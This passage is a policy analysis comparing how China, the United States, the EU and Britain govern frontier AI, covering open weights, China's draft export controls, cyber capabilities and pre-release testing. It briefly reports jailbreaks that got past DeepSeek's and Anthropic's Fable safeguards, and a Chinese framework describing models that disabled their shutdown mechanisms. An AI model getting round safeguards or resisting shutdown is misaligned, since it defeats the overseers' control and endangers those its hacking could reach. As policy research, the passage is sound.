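A shortage of computing power explains much of the policy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Companies with few chips struggle even to serve their own customers. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

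Open weights also spread Chinese technology abroad. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

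There is also a security argument for open weights, based on the sense of *anquan* that means freedom from foreign control. A ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot examine the system, and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but the ministry still depends on a provider. With its own copy of the weights, the ministry can run the model offline and train it on classified data. Cheung and Wang conclude that open weights fit Beijing's security priorities well, despite seeming to conflict with its desire for control.

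Openness can help defenders as well. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Outside researchers can also test a published model repeatedly, change it and look for hidden behaviour without the developer's permission, although they can't tell what it will do just by reading its weights.

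### What a release cannot undo

Attackers get the same freedom, and the developer cannot take it back. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. Attackers can sometimes get round a model's safeguards without retraining it. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by repeating the request.

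A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the hardware, has better models. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that dissidents are also unlikely to threaten Party rule with an open model, because the equipment can cost millions of dollars and the state closely watches the platforms they would need to reach the public.

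The hardware argument is less convincing for hackers, who can rent computers and don't need to reach a mass audience. According to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The report shows that misuse has already happened, but doesn't establish whether the hackers had downloaded the weights or used an online service.

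At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Nankai University scholar Chen Bing suggested three levels of control over open-source release. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed.

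Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or help them find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion would be very hard to apply, because almost any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities. A workable rule would have to specify how capable a model must be at finding them before its publication is banned.

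CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that regulators lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so they will make some mistakes. They can later lift a restriction on a harmless model, but they cannot take back a dangerous one after approving its release, which favours starting with strict limits. China's voluntary guidance is still much looser than that, although standards officials have begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

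### The security minister's warning about American models

The most detailed official account of the cyber threat concerns closed American models. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in the CAC's magazine that listed six major risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations can now find vulnerabilities quickly and in bulk, chain them into an attack path, and complete complex intrusions automatically. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, but did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

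China's intelligence chief listed hacking second among his concerns about AI, after the risk that "hostile forces" would use it to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. His other concerns were espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he saw AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and rivalry with other countries. That focus is to be expected from an intelligence chief and doesn't make his description of the hacking threat wrong. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had given a similar warning in June. Reports of software vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, though Martin notes that attacks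 have not yet risen to match.

Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking. Martin's news outlet reported on leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Beijing routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

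He also criticised "closed-source ecosystems", which fits Beijing's support for open models but is hard to reconcile with his warning. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos, Chinese defenders could use it to find and fix flaws in the power grid, but every hostile group he fears could use it to find the same flaws. China cannot make an American company add safeguards, but it can strengthen its own networks and develop its own models for defence.

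### Chemistry and biology

The Chinese government has said much less about weapons. Its arms control white paper, published in late 2025, warned of new risks involving AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI found that the white paper did not address AI's potential role in biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, or its misuse in cyberattacks. The omission of biology is surprising because TC260's framework had covered it since 2024.

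The CAC partly filled this gap in September 2026, when it warned of risks from combining AI and biology. It has not since required developers to test what someone could learn from a model about making a pathogen. The strictest new measure on biology is in the October export proposal, which would ban the export of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes. The ban could keep laboratory techniques from spreading, but it would not stop a foreign user from asking a Chinese chatbot about them.

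### The July consultations

Officials began closed-door talks with AI companies in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary of that report, describes possible licences for closed and open-weight models. Officials also discussed restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law. The strictest option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi called for more open source,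 and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 before the end of the month.

Xi's first point was openness and his second was security, and Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. He also infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because they have the means to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights and did not use them.

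### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science published a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Exports of 14 would be banned, and the other 26 would need a licence. In answers to reporters published the same day, the commerce ministry said the ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the licence requirement would cover technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities.

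For frontier models, the licence requirement would cover much more than the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists saved versions from important stages of training, source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it well and running it fast. How the rules would treat a covered model depends on how it leaves China:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
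|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Published the weights before the rules take effect | Outside the controls |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's computers | Licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |

Open weights therefore fall under the draft, but the controls on them are light. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that models already released would be exempt and future releases would get automatic licences. The ministry calls this procedure *jibao jichu* (即报即出), which roughly means that the technology can leave the country as soon as the company declares it. That leaves little time to check whether a model is dangerous.

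It isn't clear how the ban on malware technology would apply to general-purpose models. Most strong coding models can write malicious code if a user gets past their safeguards. If officials interpreted the ban broadly, it would stop the release of nearly every leading Chinese model, which would contradict the promise of automatic licences. They seem more likely to apply it only to tools made for attacks, but then a hacker abroad could legally download a general-purpose model that can do much of what those tools do.

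### Thresholds that measure size and rank

The draft counts a model as a frontier model if it meets any one of three tests: 10^26 operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had passed the training threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

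The two numbers give such different results because of a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time, as its name indicates. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the threshold. If every parameter were active, it would take 4.3 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold.

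The parameter count covers Chinese models that the computing threshold misses, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with just under two trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to avoid because the ranking can be based on overall performance, a special skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft does not say who would do the ranking. A model could need a licence because it ranked among the world's ten safest, while a smaller model that was very good at hacking might not need one.

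None of the three tests directly measures danger. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data". Regulators define important data as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The condition could exempt some models, but the definition is so broad that it may exempt very few.

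### Who decides, and where the draft stands

The commerce and science ministries write the catalogue together, and exporters must judge for themselves whether it covers their technology. The CAC, which reviews chatbots before launch, did not co-issue the draft, and the draft does not connect export licences to the CAC's security assessment. A developer could therefore publish weights abroad without officials ever testing the model.

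The ministries allowed a month for comments, until mid-November. Ding and Anderson still described the controls as a draft after that, and there were no widespread reports of a final version by early December 2026. One part has applied since 16 October and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. Exporting includes selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its owner to a foreigner. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary register like this, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

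Registration has not stopped open releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that, within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published technology as open source and licensed it abroad. Its source is Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster, which had good reason to reassure foreign users. But Concordia AI also concluded in late October that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

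The exemption for published technology could encourage developers to rush releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final. A developer that rushed would probably have less time for safety tests.

### What developers removed or held back

Several companies went further than the draft would require. In late October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters. The company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but kept the general programming material.

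Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so the filtering doubled the failure rate. But K3.1 Pro still did better than the earlier Kimi model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would give anyone who downloaded them a better hacking tool than before.

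General programming skill probably explains most of the model's remaining hacking ability, since someone who understands software well can often work out how to break it. An attacker could also retrain the model on the material that Moonshot removed, much of which is presumably still online. Retraining would take money and skill, so filtering is more useful against amateurs than against a government. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that filtering strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk.

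Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If an American company has a stronger closed model, Moonshot can publish an open one nearly as strong and still meet that aim, even though only the closed model has an operator who can block a criminal's account.

Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm. Z.ai instead staged the release of GLM-5.3, using the delay to warn organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August. A staged release gives defenders time to fix known flaws and, unlike removing functions, doesn't make the model less useful to them, but attackers get the full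 model once the weights are published.

Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private, so it can still monitor customers and cut them off. Its motive could be safety, revenue or both. Alibaba had also kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and Chinese media reported a dispute within the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all weights and managers who wanted income from paid access. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed too. Chinese companies were therefore keeping some models closed as part of their business long before the export draft.

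### Safety, commerce or retaliation?

The commerce ministry gives safety as its main reason for the AI controls. It says AI attack tools could be used against infrastructure, the defence industry and government networks, and could threaten national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. It also repeats Xi's language about keeping AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gave foreign readers the same explanation. The bans on malware technology and on exports involving pathogens fit this safety rationale well.

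Concern about misuse doesn't explain the draft rules for frontier models well. The draft makes publishing weights one of the easiest kinds of export, while a company that wants to install an unpublished model for a single foreign bank needs an ordinary licence. A government worried above all about misuse would make publishing weights the hardest kind of export, because it can't be reversed. ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property. That explains why they cover training methods and source code, which developers usually keep secret even when they publish weights. It doesn't fully explain the generous treatment of weights, which also contain valuable work. For now, the benefits of open models to Chinese industry and diplomacy seem to outweigh concerns about both misuse and intellectual property.

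Retaliation is also plausible. Washington had blocked foreign access to some of Anthropic's strongest models on 12 June, the same month the Chinese consultations began. By the time Semafor published *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the United States was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Beijing was promising to respond. There is also a precedent from 2020, when China added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

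The ministry calls the revision routine and denies aiming it at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura disagrees, telling Bloomberg that Beijing is targeting industries in which it has a growing advantage. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which supports his view because they have little to do with dangerous AI. But the draft lets nearly all open models through, so it does not punish American users and makes more sense as preparation for retaliation than as retaliation itself. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply. An automatic licence makes this easier, since officials could later stop granting it automatically.

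The developers' precautions are somewhat better evidence of concern about safety. Ding and Anderson link them to the export proposal, but the dates only partly fit. Z.ai staged its release two months before the draft appeared. Moonshot announced its filtered model about a week after the draft, but it must have chosen the training data well before that. The companies may have been responding to the private summer talks, to the breaches that American laboratories reported, or to the risk that a hacking scandal would drive away foreign customers.

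A cyberattack that harms China itself might persuade Beijing to restrict open weights. Webster considers that possible, and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says in the firm's podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that a major security incident could change the government's position. She expects the government would then close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, instead of sharing what had happened. Officials could readily use the export catalogue to block later models, but the model used in the attack would still be on other people's computers.

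## How does China's approach differ from those of the United States, Britain and the European Union?

Chinese law requires official approval before a company launches a public chatbot, and officials mostly examine what the chatbot will say. American law doesn't generally require approval before a model is launched. In June 2026, however, Washington issued an export order over the hacking ability of two Anthropic models, which led the company to switch them off when customers were already using them. Beijing is not publicly known to have withdrawn a released Chinese model for that reason. The EU's and American states' laws on frontier models deal mainly with catastrophic harm, but they let developers write most of the safety rules they must follow.

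The main rules compare as follows in early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | China | European Union | US states | US federal government | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Binding rules: mostly content, discrimination and privacy. Guidance adds weapons and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Cyberattack; voluntary tests add biology and chemistry | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
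| What triggers a duty | A public service that could sway opinion | More than 10^25 training operations, or similar capability | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Nothing; a classified hacking threshold triggers voluntary review | Nothing |
| Who tests | Developer or contractor; the CAC checks | Developer; the European Commission may also test | Developer; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Developer, CAISI and security agencies | Developer and AISI |
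| Before release? | Yes, with official approval | Yes, without official approval | Yes, without official approval | By agreement | By agreement |
| What is published | Names of filed services, not test results | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | Safety frameworks; in California, also a report on each new model | Nothing required | Whatever AISI chooses |
| Incident deadline | 1 to 4 hours for serious network incidents | 2 days for the worst infrastructure failures, 5 for serious cyber breaches | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
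| Internal models | Ethics review; no notice to the CAC | Checks during development as well as after release | California receives regular risk summaries | Voluntary monitoring | By agreement |
| Penalties | Correction orders, suspension of the service | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: up to $1 million per violation | None in the June order on testing | None specific to frontier models |

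### One model in California and the European Union

Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Like the Hangzhou company's model in the earlier example, it is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and engineers use it internally for three months before the public launch.

The company falls under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold. It must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

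California's rules also cover the three months of internal use. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These summaries are normally due every three months, so the first might arrive just as the company launches the model. The company must publish a transparency report before the launch, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to go ahead.

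In the European Union (EU), the company would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it would. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with computing power above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Most developers can show they meet the resulting obligations by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A company that doesn't sign the code has to prove compliance another way.

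Under the Code, the company sorts its models into risk tiers according to measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that none of its current models has reached. Zhang and colleagues explain that the company must also estimate when its models will reach that tier, so that the authorities can prepare. The company repeats lighter tests at "trigger points", which it can tie to computing power, stages of development or the number of users. Testing therefore starts before launch, although the company does most of it.

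In China, the same company would not have to tell the CAC anything during the three months of internal use. It would then need official approval to open the chatbot to the public. The assessment required for approval could catch a politically unacceptable answer but would not measure the model's hacking ability. California and the EU would require the company to examine that ability but would let it decide whether to launch.

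If the company had used only 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's presumption would still apply but California's law would not. According to estimates ChinaTalk cited in October, no released Chinese model had reached California's threshold, but the largest had reached about twice the EU's. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe can't avoid the systemic-risk duties by publishing the weights, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover those duties.

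### How much can self-written rules achieve?

A developer that writes its own safety framework can set a high threshold and still comply fully. California can penalize a company for breaking its framework, but for a hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.05% of revenue. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $60 million. The EU's fine is the stronger deterrent, though both are small compared with what a successful frontier model can earn.

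Besides imposing fines, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market, The Next Web reported that month. It could therefore challenge a company's claim that a model is safe, rather than only check whether the paperwork is complete.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks, and to "describe in detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. Illinois addresses the problem of self-assessment more directly by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but may have no power to object that the promises were weak.

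The definition of risk also affects how much a framework must cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with New York's bill as it then stood, which counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in it, and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it. California left out these conditions, so its developers have fewer grounds for excluding an unlikely disaster from their frameworks.

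President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding those laws generally takes an act of Congress.

Zhang and colleagues see governments converging on frontier safety policies, and note that the dangers named in SB 53 closely match those in TC260's framework. But SB 53 is an American statute, while TC260's framework is Chinese guidance that companies are free to ignore.

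Chinese officials can check a chatbot's political answers by reading them, but judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes expertise and computing power that most regulators lack. Developers have both, which helps explain why Western governments rely on them to assess such risks.

### Washington's restrictions on frontier models

The US federal government has no frontier AI law to enforce. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order expressly does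 not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Ten days later the government used export controls instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

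The government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable, the version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials said a trusted partner had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side was right. If Anthropic was right, the order removed a model that was no more dangerous in this respect than others still on sale.

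The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

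De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks it reasonable in principle for a government to review such models before release, but objects that the American process had no published criteria, timetable or clear legal basis. She proposes that officials keep the tests secret but publish the capability level that triggers a review, as they long did with the strength of encryption software under export rules.

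Her proposal would bring Washington closer to one of the better features of the Chinese system. A developer in Beijing can look up the risk categories and pass marks for chatbots before it applies, while an American developer can't look up the NSA's threshold. But if the government published everything, developers could train a model to pass the exact tests, and attackers could learn what the government can detect. The Chinese system isn't always predictable either. In 2023, companies had to wait months to launch their chatbots.

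The American framework was complete by early August but remained confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. If a company says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it passed, failed or never applied. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

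Late in September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers: each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to other systems, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor does the same, and independent board members oversee the results. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it could catch a model that breaks out before anyone outside the company has used it.

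The Chinese industry's safety commitments include testing before release, but they have no system of outside auditors and board oversight comparable to the American one. Most of the American system is not yet in place, though. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its commitments could face legal action for deceptive practices.

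Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. One of them, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require an NSA review before release.

### Testers and their powers

CAISI, the American testing centre, relies on voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Britain's AISI also needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release, and it can't block a launch, because Britain has no statute on frontier models. AISI has still tested much of the field, and its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note.

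Both institutes can test most leading Chinese models without asking the developers, because the weights are public. Claude's weights are not public, so a Chinese institute has no equivalent way to test it before launch.

The CAC can refuse a filing, a power that CAISI and AISI lack, but the Chinese institutes that test for dangerous capabilities are not known to share this power. The European Commission comes closest to combining a mandate to examine catastrophic risk with a legal right to test. It has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well the Commission will use it.

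Anthropic's case also shows the limits of pre-release testing. The US government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The government still restricted the model days after its release because of a narrower technique. Mandatory testing would have the same weakness, since a few weeks of tests cannot cover everything millions of users will try.

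CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes Beijing's emerging system as one of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Outside testing for dangerous capabilities remains voluntary. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

### Does the West fear the machine and China fear disorder?

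The difference is often summarized as Westerners worrying about AI turning on humanity while Beijing worries about AI upsetting society. There is some support for this view. In September 2026, two people who had worked on AI at Anthropic, one of whom had just resigned, said publicly that AI could kill everyone. CNA reported the same month that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable.

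That shorthand describes American policy poorly. Trump's June order deals with hackers, stolen intellectual property and weak computer networks, and in one section he directs prosecutors to pursue criminals who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't mention models that resist control. The June export order also focused on people, barring foreigners from using the models. The federal government did address AI systems that misbehave in the September accord, but only through voluntary commitments.

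The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation of human behaviour as a risk alongside weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. A Chinese regulator would recognise this concern, but the EU and the CAC would disagree about which political messages are harmful.

Chinese concerns about AI extend beyond public order. TC260 warned in 2024 that AI might one day seek power and compete with people for control, and its 2026 framework describes models that disabled their shutdown mechanisms. These concerns are closer to the fears of Western safety researchers than anything in Washington's June order. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ mainly in how they frame and prioritise them.

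Tse works with experts in both countries and has an interest in their co-operation, but the documents support him on which risks are named, though less on what the state enforces. In China, a chatbot that gives too many unacceptable political answers fails a compulsory test, while resistance to shutdown comes up in voluntary guidance. The shorthand therefore describes China's binding rules on chatbots fairly well, but not what its experts and standards officials fear. In the West, it fits some researchers and parts of US state and European laws much better than it fits the White House.

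### An assessment of 24 countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to compare countries more systematically in their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference. They assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, including China, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. They gave each country one of five grades on each of 22 indicators, which were grouped into six dimensions. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

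| Dimension | Share of grades in the top two | Weakest indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation within government | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registration, auditing and detection of anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| International co-ordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
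| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control over deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 of 24 |

Governments have generally made more progress in writing rules than in checking whether anyone follows them. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents. To reach the second-highest grade on reporting, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific case. The last condition is a good one because it excludes systems that have rules but no evidence of use.

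The method can't show whether China's system is better than the others. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't combine the grades into a score or ranking for any country, and they warn against reading the results that way. They relied on public information, so a secretive government could get lower grades than an open one with similar arrangements. It would be hard to give the American testing framework credit, for example. The Cyberspace Administration of China's role in the conference is another reason for caution about any comparison involving China, though others can check the work against the published criteria.

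Some of the assessment's counting rules also strongly affect its results. It gives no credit for general cybersecurity rules, which excludes China's reporting deadlines of one to four hours. Laws passed by individual US states can count, which helps the United States, and a single EU regulation counts for France, Germany and Italy. The assessment stopped at 31 August 2026, so it leaves out TC260's third framework and the White House accord, which came later.

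A bigger problem for comparing China with the West is that the indicators mostly record whether an arrangement exists. One covers whether a country has safety assessments before release, but not whether those assessments test for political content or for help with weapons, so two countries could earn the same credit for very different tests. Similarly, a country can get the top grade for incident reporting without requiring reports of near misses, such as a model that escapes its developer's computers but has not yet done any damage.

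## What have China's talks with other governments produced?

National reporting rules are of limited use when a model escapes in one country and does damage in another. China has discussed such risks with other governments since 2023. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December there was no public sign that anyone had used the channel. The only specific limit on AI that both governments have put in writing dates from 2024 and concerns nuclear weapons.

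| Meeting | In writing from both sides | Said by one side, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | No duty to test or hold back a model |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | How the two would discuss AI |
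| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | An American account of a promise on military AI |

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit on 1 November 2023, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because a model did not follow human intent. China thus endorsed a description of loss of control close to that of Western safety researchers well before Xi used the term about AI. But the declaration was a compromise text from a British summit, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese officials' views than TC260's framework is. The next day, a smaller group of governments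 and companies, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing models before release.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. The two governments have repeated versions of these positions since.

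The meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024 had a more definite result. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, reports that the two leaders agreed to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans. This sets a clear rule for the final order but does not cover the steps before it. If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, a commander with six minutes to respond would still make the decision, but might have no time to check the system's recommendation.

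### The dialogue and the incident channel

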